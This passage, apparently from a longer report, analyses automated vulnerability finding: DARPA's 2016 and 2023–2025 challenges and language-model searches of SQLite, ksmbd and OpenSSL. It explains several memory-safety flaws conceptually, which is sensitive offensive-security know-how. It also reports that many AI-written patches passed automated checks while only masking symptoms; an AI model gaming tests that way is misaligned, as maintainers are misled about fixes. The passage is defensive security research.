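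| Machine | Final score | Programs it exploited | Points gained or lost by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | +1,630 |
| Doing nothing | 258,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | −17,197 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | −24,690 |

Only Mayhem and Xandra gained points by patching, and the other five finished below the estimated score of a machine that did nothing. That estimate may be somewhat too high, because some teams may have held back exploits that no longer worked on their patched opponents. Team Shellphish's own estimate was 255,678, which would also have taken third place.

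The machines exploited only 20 of the 82 programs in the final. Team Shellphish had expected about 70%, the share that machines had crashed in the qualifier. A crash was enough to prove a vulnerability in the qualifier, but the final required control of the processor or a leak of secret data. Shellphish's machine, Mechanical Phish, found exploitable crashes in over 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15, partly because of a stray line in its code.

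Team Shellphish expected many attacks, so it programmed Mechanical Phish to patch almost every program. According to Davidson's figures, the system lost 25,308 points on programs that nobody exploited and gained 13,162 on the others. Ten of its 78 patches broke the program, and seven slowed it too much. The team later calculated that it would have come second if it had never patched, and first if it had patched each program only after launching its own exploit against it.

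Patching every program could have scored better than doing nothing only if the patches were nearly flawless. According to fuzyll's scores, a machine that did nothing would have lost 25,900 points to attacks. A machine that took all 82 programs offline for one round each would have lost about 16,400. That leaves a gain of at most 9,500 points, which patches would have eliminated if they reduced availability by an average of 3.5%.

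Price and colleagues conclude that the machines should have patched only after a successful attack. This advice suits the contest better than it suits a real company. An exploited program in the contest lost half its points for the round and could recover in the next, but a company cannot take back customer records that an attacker has copied. Successful attacks are also hard to detect. Team Shellphish found this very difficult even in the contest, where it could see most of the network traffic.

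Xandra exploited only four programs but had the strongest defence. Nguyen-Tuong, Melski and colleagues report in *Xandra* that the system came first in security and second in availability. Davidson counts one case in which an opponent got past its defences, on one program for one round.

Opponents' patches could also be traps. Price and colleagues describe a team that added a fake buffer overflow to most of its patched programs. The other machines' analysis tools could trigger it, but the contest's hardware could not, so several opponents wasted attacks on it. Team Shellphish did not run its heavier analysis on opponents' patches because it feared they might contain code designed to crash or slow its tools.

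### Mayhem's breakdown

Mayhem patched only ten programs. Its developers had written a separate system to decide when a patch would do more good than harm, and Mayhem came first in availability. It was also strong in attack at first, having exploited ten programs by round 49, while Mechanical Phish had exploited six.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*, Brumley recalls that Mayhem stopped making submissions after round 40 and that the organisers refused to restart it. According to fuzyll, Mayhem was idle for about the last 30 rounds because it took too long to receive data. TechBeacon (2016) reported that Mayhem eventually recovered and suggested that it might have deliberately withheld submissions because it calculated that the risks were too high. Brumley's account of a crash is more credible because his team asked for the restart.

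The breakdown barely affected Mayhem's score. From round 40 to the end, it earned 153,715 points, compared with 154,100 for a machine that did nothing. Its lead of almost 12,000 points over that baseline came entirely from the first 40 rounds. None of its rivals caught up, because most were still losing points because of their own patches.

### Mayhem against human teams

The next day, Mayhem entered the hacking contest for human teams at DEF CON, a large security conference also in Las Vegas. The contest's organisers had switched to DECREE and the machine contest's rules so that Mayhem could take part. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, told DARPA that any finish except last place would be "shocking".

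Mayhem came last of 15 teams. LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) lists it with 72,047 points, just behind the 14th team's 73,368 but far below the winners' 113,555. Brumley says Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. Mayhem's developers had built it for the contest's rules, which were new to the human teams, so the result probably overstates how well it compares with them.

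People and machines also had different strengths. Brumley, who also mentored the winning human team, recalls that its members suspected a line of code was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit because it could track a complicated series of branches exactly. Humans were better at guessing which code looked tricky and at inventing new kinds of attack, while Mayhem searched only for the kinds its developers had programmed. *Mechanical Phish* (2018) discusses how that system assisted human players at DEF CON, where Shellphish's human team finished tenth.

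### What the machines could do outside the contest

DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) quotes Walker calling the final "clear proof of principle" for automated defence at machine speed. The machines completed the whole loop of finding, proving and patching vulnerabilities without help. Davidson reports that they found and patched re-creations of famous flaws, including Heartbleed, in under five minutes. According to TechBeacon, Xandra also found a bug the contest's designers had not known about.

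But the machines in the contest knew that every program contained a flaw, while nobody had marked the software with the real Heartbleed flaw as vulnerable. The contest programs were also far smaller than most real network software. Even so, Davidson acknowledges that the machines missed many vulnerabilities.

Before the final, Brumley's group had run Mayhem on 37,391 real programs from Debian, a version of Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs at 28 cents each and produced 250 exploits that opened a command line, at $21 each. These prices are low, but Brumley does not say how many of the 250 programs run with special privileges or accept data from strangers. An exploit for an ordinary program that users run on their own files may give an attacker no access they didn't already have.

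Walker compared the final to the Wright brothers' first flight and hoped it would help attackers lose their inherent advantage sooner. That has not clearly happened. The contest's machines patched within minutes, but Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers' fixes were arriving no faster in 2026.

Brumley's forecast has held up better. In IEEE Spectrum in 2019, he expected machines to work with human experts "for a good while" before eventually handling the job alone, and Google's engineers still review CodeMender's patches for OSS-Fuzz. His view of what people do better than machines has held up less well. A language model found the FFmpeg flaw, which seems to require the intuition for noticing tricky code that he had credited to people.

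## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025

DARPA held a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025 and built it around language models. The entrants were again cyber reasoning systems, DARPA's term for programs that had to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. This time they searched the source code of real open-source projects written in C and Java, and did not attack one another.

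Forty-two teams competed for seven places in the final. In the August 2024 semifinal, according to DARPA (2024), their systems found 22 planted flaws, patched 15 and found a real bug in the database SQLite. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the 2025 final and draws on the finalists' code, the organisers' database and conversations with the teams. Many of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but the scores they analyse come from the organisers.

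### Rules and scoring

The final lasted about 143 hours. Each system could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers sent out 53 challenges based on real projects, from libexif, an image library with 16,000 lines of code, to Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million.

The organisers had planted 63 flaws in these projects. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old vulnerabilities, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. In some challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In others, it had 6 hours and was pointed to a recent change, as if a developer had just submitted it.

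To prove a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it through one of the project's fuzzing harnesses. Unlike in the 2016 final, a crash was enough, so a proof did not show that an attacker could do more than crash the program.

Systems could earn points in four ways:

- up to 2 points for a proof
- up to 6 points for a patch
- up to 1 point for judging whether an alert from a code-scanning tool was correct
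- up to 7 points for a bundle, which linked the proof, patch and alert that concerned the same flaw

The first three lost value over time, according to the formula

multiplier = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

Suppose a system proves a flaw 3 hours into a 12-hour challenge and patches it at the 6-hour mark. The proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points and the patch earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. Linking the two in a bundle adds half their sum, about 3.1, for a total of about 9.4. A system that stopped after the proof would earn less than a fifth of that. But a bundle with a wrong link lost points.

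The organisers also multiplied each challenge's score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. This penalised occasional mistakes lightly but large numbers of wrong guesses heavily. A system that was right half the time lost about 6% of its score, while one that was right a quarter of the time lost about 32%.

A system that did nothing would have scored zero in the AI Cyber Challenge, although it would have placed third in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. Teams therefore had good reason to build systems that patched vulnerabilities.

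### Three ways to build a system

Team Atlanta, which combined Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, built an ensemble called Atlantis. The team added any technique that found something the others missed. Several bug finders, including ordinary fuzzers, symbolic execution and language models, ran in parallel and exchanged inputs. Atlantis also had eight patching agents, two of them existing coding tools, and stopped as soon as one agent produced a valid patch.

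Trail of Bits, the company whose machine did not reach the 2016 final, divided the work of its system, Buttercup, into fixed steps. Buttercup used language models only where conventional tools fell short, for example to write inputs that might reach untested code. For patching, one agent looked for the root cause, another wrote the fix, and others retrieved code or analysed failed attempts. The company avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones were good enough for small, well-defined tasks.

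Theori, a security company, let language models direct most of the work in its system, RoboDuck. Models and a code-scanning tool flagged places where the code looked wrong, and RoboDuck ranked these bug candidates by the probability a model assigned to its own verdict. Other agents then tried to reach the suspicious code and trigger the flaw. If they failed, RoboDuck could still submit a patch without a proof, but only if at least 45 minutes had passed and its earlier proofs had gone well.

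### One flaw from candidate to patch

Shadowsocks-libev is a program that sends internet traffic through an encrypted proxy. The organisers planted five flaws in its function for reading JSON, a text format often used for settings. Each flaw let the function read past the end of the memory that held the text.

A typical mistake of this kind involves special characters, which JSON can write as a backslash, the letter u and four digits. If a file ends after the second digit and the function doesn't check that four characters remain, it reads past the end of the data into memory used for something else.

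RoboDuck would first have a model read the function and list the missing check as a possible flaw. Buttercup's agent would look for the flaw and write an input to trigger it in a single step, while fuzzers mutated ordinary files. Either method can produce a file that ends too early. When the system runs this file through the harness, AddressSanitizer stops the program and reports the line with the forbidden read.

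The system must then determine whether the crash is new. All five flaws were in the same function and differed only in their line numbers, so systems that grouped crashes by function counted several flaws as one.

Next, a patching agent receives the crash report and the surrounding code and adds the missing length check. The system compiles the program, reruns it on the file that caused the crash and usually runs the project's own tests. The organisers then tested each patch against every team's proofs of the flaw, so a patch that prevented the crash for only one file was likely to fail.

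Three systems also fixed Shadowsocks flaws that they had never triggered. They had found the same mistake in several places and corrected every instance at once.

### Results and percentages

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities and produced 11 patches for them. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by contest manager Carney, lists all 11 patches under Java, three of them without a proof. Systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, compared with two hours in the semifinal.

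DARPA first announced that the systems had found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. It later changed these figures to 86% and 68% because it had counted 70 planted flaws when there were only 63. The number of flaws found and the number patched stayed the same.

| | Semifinal | Final, as first announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
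| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |

In the final, the systems patched 68% of all planted flaws and 80% of those they found. DARPA incorrectly describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified. Better systems were only part of the reason for the rise since the semifinal, because the final also had different projects, fewer restrictions on computing and only the seven best teams.

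These totals combine the results of seven systems, so a flaw counts as found if any of them found it. The submission counts in Zhang and colleagues imply that Atlantis, the system from the most successful team, Team Atlanta, proved 43 flaws and had 31 patches accepted. If all of those were planted flaws, Atlantis found 68% of the planted flaws and patched 49%, and these are the highest its rates could be. A maintainer who runs one system should expect rates closer to these than to the pooled ones.

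### What a success cost

DARPA also advertised a cost of about $152 per successful task. A success could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a bundle, so fixing one flaw could produce several successes. The teams spent $359,000 in total, enough for about 2,360 successes at $152 each. But the tables in Zhang and colleagues list only about 430 distinct correct submissions, which comes to about $830 each. Duplicates probably explain much of the difference, since one system, Lacrosse, produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed.

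The cost per accepted patch is more useful to a maintainer. Dividing each team's total cost by its number of accepted patches gives about $1,600 for Theori, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. These figures include failed searches but exclude two years of development. At the specialist rate of $1,000 a day assumed earlier, the same money would pay for between 1.5 and 3.5 days of work.

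### Why Team Atlanta won

The table combines figures that Zhang and colleagues published. Points for bundles and alerts make up the rest of each score.

| Team | Final score | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | $75,400 |
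| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta won mainly because its system, Atlantis, kept running. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Buttercup shows no activity after the third and RoboDuck none after the fourth, and Atlantis built most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped. 42-b3yond-6ug came second in points for proofs but lost most of its patches to a bug in its submission system. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes Team Atlanta's patching agents, explains that nobody could restart a system during the contest, so a fault in one part could stop all of it. The organisers had held three unscored rounds beforehand (*ATLANTIS*, 2025), which exposed some problems but evidently not all.

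Accuracy decided second place. Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits without its penalty of 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions.

The final ranking is therefore weak evidence about which architecture is best. The Java challenges allow a fairer comparison because the organisers released nearly all of them in the first two phases, when most systems still worked. On these challenges, Theori earned the most points for proofs (31.6, against 27.0 for Team Atlanta), and Team Atlanta earned the most for patches. This comparison is still imperfect because Atlantis failed on every challenge from one Java project.

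### Comparison with plain fuzzing

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same planted flaws. They gave each relevant harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeated the test three times. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The experiment took 8,906 processor hours, which would cost about $450 at an assumed 5 cents an hour.

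The fuzzers had an advantage because the researchers ran them only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, while the contest systems had to divide their time among as many as 55 harnesses in one project. Still, more than half of the planted flaws did not require a language model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The organisers had made some flaws easy to trigger in order to test patching.

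The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Language models probably account for most of these. The system described in All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, which used only parallel fuzzing and language models, found several of the 22.

Triggering one of the flaws in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, requires an input that contains compressed data. If a fuzzer changes a random byte in compressed data, the program usually cannot decompress it and never reaches the vulnerable code. A model can instead write a short script that creates the content and then compresses it. Models also handled web-address encoding and spreadsheet formats, where random changes are similarly likely to produce invalid files.

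Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges that pointed to a recent change. The changes with planted flaws were short, between 163 and 1,407 lines, so a model could read all of the new code. Finding these flaws is more like a developer's review of each change before accepting it than a search through millions of lines of old code in which nobody suspects a flaw.

Some failures had little to do with how hard a flaw was to understand. Only UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer could detect a flaw in the video decoder dav1d, and Buttercup was the only system to use that tool correctly. A flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded valid proofs. Wireshark's harnesses took up over 20 gigabytes and filled some systems' disks.

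Other flaws were too hard for every system. Two in curl, a program for transferring data, required calculations such as encryption, and the models kept making mistakes. In PDFBox, six flaws that made the program freeze or run out of memory shared a harness. One of them was easy to trigger and kept stopping the search before it reached the others. A person might have fixed that flaw and continued, but no system tried this.

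Planted flaws have an advantage over real ones because the organisers know how many there are, so they could count the flaws that were missed as well as those that were found. OSS-Fuzz can count only the bugs it finds. However, the contest's success rate applies only to flaws like the ones the organisers chose. Some were artificial backdoors with the word "flag" in the code, which could be fixed just by removing them.

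The supplied harnesses also made the task easier. A contest system given harnesses like GStreamer's would have missed most of the code, as OSS-Fuzz did. The five challenges without harnesses did not count towards the score, so the contest measured how well systems search code already prepared for fuzzing.

### Patches that passed the tests but were wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler patching agents: Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, and a basic agent for security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and received a working proof for each flaw. Together they correctly patched 36 of the 63 flaws.

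Many of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong. Two reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 passing patches from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of the 57 from the other agent (46%).

In some cases the agent removed the symptom but left the cause, for example by limiting how many times a loop could run instead of correcting the mistake that made it run forever. Other patches changed behavior that should have stayed the same. In Commons Compress, a library for archives, a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) could make the program write outside the folder the user had chosen. The fix should have rejected only dangerous links, but one patch turned relative links into absolute ones, which would break harmless links if the user later moved the folder. In Shadowsocks, a patch stopped the crash but made part of the function's encoding code unreachable.

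Running both agents cost $341 in model fees, and reviewing their patches took two person-weeks. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, those 80 hours would cost $8,000, over twenty times the model fees.

The contest counted 43 planted flaws as patched, but it is unclear how many of those patches had such errors. At the same error rates, 16 to 20 would be faulty. The true number may be lower, because the organisers tested patches against proofs from all the teams. Zhang and colleagues point to the contest's accuracy rates, which were 84% for Team Atlanta, 79% for Trail of Bits and 32% for Theori. But unnecessary patches count as inaccurate in these rates even if they work, and the rates depend on automatic tests, which cannot detect the errors that the reviewers found.

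### Real vulnerabilities and use after the contest

The 18 real vulnerabilities the systems found are better evidence than the planted ones that the systems could be useful outside the contest. Systemd's maintainers independently found and fixed one of the 18 at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real vulnerabilities in 10 projects, 12 of them patched. Every team had found at least one. Most of the Java vulnerabilities could do no more than crash a program by exhausting its memory or call stack, and only two of the ten in C were buffer overflows.

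All seven teams released their systems as open-source software, but outsiders could hardly use them. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that each system depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed after the contest. They built a framework that runs such systems on ordinary computers and adapted Atlantis to it. The adapted system found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of high severity, in 8 projects already in OSS-Fuzz. This test avoids the problem of planted flaws, though these projects also came with harnesses.

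DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time the programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data-storage tool Redis. DARPA paid out $830,000 in prизes, an average of $10,000 per vulnerability, but this does not show what the searches cost.

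The teams have kept looking for vulnerabilities since then. Carney told Cybersecurity Dive that Team Atlanta had found flaws in U-Boot, which starts many embedded devices, and in several Apache libraries. Theori sells its system under the name Xint and reports vulnerabilities in the databases Postgres and MariaDB, the Python language and the core of Apple's operating systems.

To make these discoveries, the teams had to adapt their contest systems to find natural flaws, accept a wider range of inputs and write reports that people could read. People also chose the targets and dealt with the maintainers. The 83 vulnerabilities therefore show what teams of specialists can achieve with these tools, while the contest tested what the tools could do alone.

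DARPA had hoped to protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies, but few operators have adopted the systems. Theori has agreements with fewer than five. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some organisations trust their own security staff and others cannot get permission to use AI. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, in a project with the US Department of Health and Human Services. The devices' software often comes only as compiled code, so the company had to build an entirely new system to search it.

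## Language models searching SQLite, OpenSSL and curl

The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge mostly found planted flaws, in projects that came with harnesses. Outside the contest, researchers have used language models to search for flaws in SQLite, OpenSSL and curl, three of the most carefully tested open-source projects. SQLite is a database engine that developers build into other programs, OpenSSL encrypts network connections, and curl transfers data to and from servers. Small teams have maintained all three for over twenty years, and fuzzers had run on them for years before researchers tried language models, so a serious flaw in any of them is hard to attribute to neglect.

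### How Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite

Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, built an AI agent called Big Sleep with Google DeepMind. In 2024 they tried it on SQLite, partly because Team Atlanta's system had just found a bug there.

Developers who fix one bug often leave a similar one nearby. Attackers look for these remaining bugs by hand, a method called variant analysis. Google Project Zero thought this method would suit a language model better than an open-ended search. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones. It then gave the agent the description and text of a change and asked it to look for related flaws in the current code.

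The agent could browse the code and run SQLite in a debugger. In the successful run, which used the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, it went through these steps:

1. It read a change to the way SQLite handles the conditions in a query and guessed that SQLite might mishandle conditions on virtual tables, whose rows a program computes instead of storing.
2. It ran a modified version of a test that came with the change. The test failed because it needed an extension missing from that build.
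3. It searched the code for a virtual table it could use instead and chose generate_series, which produces a sequence of numbers.
4. It wrote queries on that table until one crashed SQLite.
5. It worked out the cause from the crash and wrote a report with a query that reproduced it.

The bug in step 5 differed slightly from the agent's guess in step 1. The guess was still useful because it led the agent to write queries for a part of SQLite that the fuzzers had not tested well.

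The flaw is a small arithmetic error. SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0. When a query sets a condition on columns 1 to 3 of generate_series, SQLite subtracts 1 and uses the result (0, 1 or 2) as a position in a short array. But a query can also set a condition on the row ID, which has the special column number −1. Subtracting 1 gives −2, so SQLite writes to memory two places before the start of the array.

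This is a stack buffer underflow, meaning that SQLite writes before the start of a buffer, whereas the photo viewer wrote past the end of one. The write damages a stored memory address that SQLite uses a moment later, and the team thought the flaw was probably exploitable. As in FFmpeg, the cause was a special value in a field that normally holds ordinary numbers.

SQLite's developers had anticipated the error and written an assertion, a check that stops the program if an assumption is false, which required the position to be 0, 1 or 2. Release versions of SQLite leave this check out, but the agent's version included it, so the assertion stopped the program as soon as the error occurred, as a sanitizer does in fuzzing.

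The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. The agent had found it before it reached an official release, so no users were at risk.

### Why fuzzing had missed it

A single short query triggers the flaw, so it is surprising that years of fuzzing had not found it. Google Project Zero found that OSS-Fuzz built SQLite without generate_series. A second harness contained a version of the function from before the mistake was introduced. A third setup could have reached the flaw, but apparently few people used it.

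The team then ran its own fuzzing trial with this third setup. After checking that the starting inputs contained "generate_series" and "rowid", it ran AFL for 150 processor hours without finding the flaw. Adding both terms to the list of words that AFL inserts into its inputs did not help much. Fuzzing seemed to find the flaw quickly only if a starting input was very close to the one that caused the crash. Code coverage was a poor guide, probably because a condition on the row ID runs much the same code as a condition on any other column.

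The trial's computing cost $7.50 at the 5 cents per processor hour assumed earlier, so the trial shows only that the flaw was not easy to find. AFL is also poorly suited to SQLite, because most random changes to a database query make it invalid. The team thought that a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities as Big Sleep. The 2024 result therefore shows that a model could find a flaw that the existing harnesses had missed, but fuzzing might still have found it.

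### A flaw that attackers already knew

The next well-known SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found was CVE-2025-6965 (CVE numbers identify publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue). In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, called it a critical flaw that only attackers had known about. He said Google had predicted that attackers were about to use it and had stopped them. He believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attack.

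Google gave The Record a more detailed account, reported in *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Its intelligence analysts had found signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day but could not immediately identify it. They passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the vulnerability.

The analysts supplied the warning, and the model helped identify a specific flaw that SQLite's developers could fix. Knowing that a flaw exists makes the search much easier, as it did for the machines in the 2016 contest, because a searcher who finds nothing knows to keep looking. If the clues also pointed to SQLite, or to one part of it, they made the search easier still. Google would not describe the clues or identify the attackers, so outsiders cannot judge how much the model contributed or how close an attack was.

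If Google's account is accurate, attackers found a critical flaw in SQLite before its defenders did, despite SQLite's long record of testing.

### Hits, misses and false alarms in 200 runs

In the 2024 search, Big Sleep reported the flaw it found after a query had crashed the program. A model that only reads code cannot confirm a flaw this way. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025), an experienced vulnerability researcher, measured how often OpenAI's o3 was right when it read code without any tools.

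The code came from ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan had already found a flaw there by hand and used it as a test. When a user who is already logged in authenticates again, ksmbd frees the memory that holds the user's record. In some cases it doesn't create a new record but still uses the old one. This is a use-after-free, which is dangerous because an attacker may be able to fill the freed memory with other data.

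Heelan first gave o3 the code that handles this one command, along with the functions it calls and the code that manages connections. He told the model to look for use-after-free bugs and to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, concluded 66 times that there was no bug, and produced 28 false reports. (These add up to 102, and Heelan does not explain why.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet never found it.

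He then repeated the experiment with the code for all of ksmbd's commands.

| | One command | All commands |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,300 | 12,000 |
| Input per run, in tokens (word fragments) | 27,000 | 100,000 |
| Runs that found the known flaw, out of 100 | 8 | 1 |
| Input tokens per success | 340,000 | 10 million |
| False reports per true one | 3.5 | about 50 |

The extra code made the search much harder. With an 8% chance of success per run, 28 runs have about a 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once, but at 1% per run it takes about 230 runs to reach the same chance. Each of those runs also takes more input, so the total input rises about thirtyfold for less than four times as much code. The 1% rests on a single success, so the true ratio could be quite different, but the result suggests why giving a model small, well-chosen pieces of a program helps.

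Heelan doesn't give a cost in dollars. Suppose a million input tokens cost $10, and an expert charges $100 an hour and takes an hour to check each report. In the first experiment, each true report would cost about $3 for the model's input and $450 for checking. In the second, the input would cost at most $100, and checking about 51 reports would cost $5,100. The model's output would add to these costs, but checking would still account for nearly all of the total.

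In the reports from the second experiment, Heelan found a real flaw he had not known about. The file-sharing protocol lets two connections share one login session. If one connection logs off while the other is handling a request, ksmbd frees the user's record even though the other connection is still using it. Spotting this in the code requires considering both connections at once and the order in which they act. An ordinary fuzzer would have trouble finding this bug because it depends on timing as well as input.

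The new flaw also showed that Heelan's proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate. His fix erased the program's reference to the user's record just after freeing the memory. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because the second connection could use the record between the two steps. Some of o3's reports on the first flaw had identified this problem, while others had suggested the same fix as Heelan.

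Heelan's hit rates are probably higher than a real search would achieve, since he knew the code in the first experiment contained a flaw and told the model what kind to look for. On the other hand, o3 dates from early 2025 and could not test its own claims. In a reply to a reader, Heelan compared the model to a fuzzer that produces samples. He argued that it doesn't matter if 99% of them are nonsense, as long as a program can check them.

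### AISLE's findings in OpenSSL

Later in 2025, the security company AISLE began reporting flaws in OpenSSL that its AI system had found. AISLE sells this system, so it has a reason to present its results favorably. But OpenSSL's developers decide which reports count as vulnerabilities and how serious they are, so the company's claims can be checked against their advisories.

AISLE says it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers. AISLE (2026) also announced 12 new vulnerabilities, which were all the ones OpenSSL fixed in its release of 27 January 2026. Ten of these are in both counts, because AISLE reported them before the end of 2025 and they received 2025 numbers. AISLE had found the other three of the 13 in September 2025, so its total is 15.

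The public records support this total. FreeBSD (2025), an operating system that includes OpenSSL, credits AISLE's Stanislav Fort with finding all three September flaws. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE's researchers with finding all 12 in January, one jointly with a researcher from another company, Metadust.

However, the "13 of 14" figure depends on counting vulnerabilities by the year in their CVE numbers. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.4* includes a flaw published in January 2025 that a Red Hat researcher found. AISLE's count leaves it out because it has a 2024 CVE number. By publication date, AISLE found only three of OpenSSL's 2025 vulnerabilities, and most of its finds were published in 2026.

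Most of the flaws were minor. Two of the September flaws were of moderate severity and one was low, while January's release had one high, one moderate and ten low. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, explains what went wrong in each of the January flaws:

| Type of error | Number | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow of a buffer on the stack | 2 | 1 high, 1 moderate |
| Other write outside a buffer | 2 | low |
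| Crash from an invalid or missing memory address | 5 | low |
| Excessive use of memory | 1 | low |
| Data left unencrypted or unsigned | 2 | low |

The high-severity flaw was the same mistake as in the photo viewer. It was in how OpenSSL handled a format for encrypted messages that secure email uses, among other things. Each message contains a short value that the receiver needs to start decryption. OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. It did this before checking that the message was authentic, so the attacker did not need a key. The likely result was a crash, but Mraz warns that an attacker might also be able to run code, depending on the mitigations in place.

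AddressSanitizer would have caught this write immediately, so OpenSSL's many fuzzers presumably never produced a message of this type valid enough to reach the copying step. Even after AISLE's report, the developers missed part of the flaw. Two weeks after the release, an engineer at another company reported that it also affected a second type of message, and OpenSSL corrected its advisory.

The moderate flaw was similar, but it was in code for reading files that usually contain a user's own private keys. Programs rarely accept such files from strangers, so attackers have few chances to exploit it.

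The two flaws that left data unprotected are the best evidence that the system could find bugs that fuzzers cannot. One was in OpenSSL's command-line tool. For certain types of signature, it signed only the first 16 megabytes of a file and then reported success. An attacker could change the last 4 megabytes of a signed 20-megabyte file, and the same tool would still accept the signature. No sanitizer would report this logic error, and triggering it takes a file far above AFL's size limit.

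The other flaw was in OCB, an encryption method that works on blocks of 16 bytes. Suppose a program encrypts a 40-byte message, which is two full blocks and 8 leftover bytes. On some processors, OpenSSL encrypted the two blocks but did not move its position forward, so it processed the first 8 bytes a second time and left the last 8 readable. OpenSSL rated the flaw as low severity because few programs call this code directly, and those that use the normal interface were safe.

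Long testing seems to have left few serious flaws for AISLE to find in OpenSSL's oldest code, while newer features had been tested less. Five of the 12 January flaws, including the two most serious, did not affect version 1.1.1 because the mistakes entered the code later. Of the other seven, only three also affected the still older version 1.0.2.

Deleting code removes any flaws in it without a search, so even attackers with better tools can't exploit them. Google maintains BoringSSL, a version of OpenSSL with many features removed. According to BoringSSL (2025), none of the three September flaws affected it. Its developers had deleted the code containing one of the flaws when they split from OpenSSL, and the other two entered OpenSSL after the split.

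AISLE also wrote or helped write the fixes for five of the 12 January flaws, which is more useful to maintainers than a report alone, though OpenSSL's own developers fixed the two most serious flaws. The advisories do not record how many of AISLE's reports OpenSSL rejected or what the search cost, so the cost per true finding cannot be calculated, as it can for Heelan's experiment.

### When several searchers find the same flaw

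Metadust's researcher reported the moderate-severity January flaw 33 days after AISLE did, while it was still secret and unpatched. Such overlap was rare in the RAND data. One duplicate among 12 flaws is too little evidence to establish a new rate, but it may not have been a coincidence. In April 2026, OpenSSL credited two AISLE researchers and one from Anthropic with the same low-severity flaw. If they found it independently, this was a second overlap between companies' searches. Ablon and Bogart thought this could happen when researchers use the same techniques.

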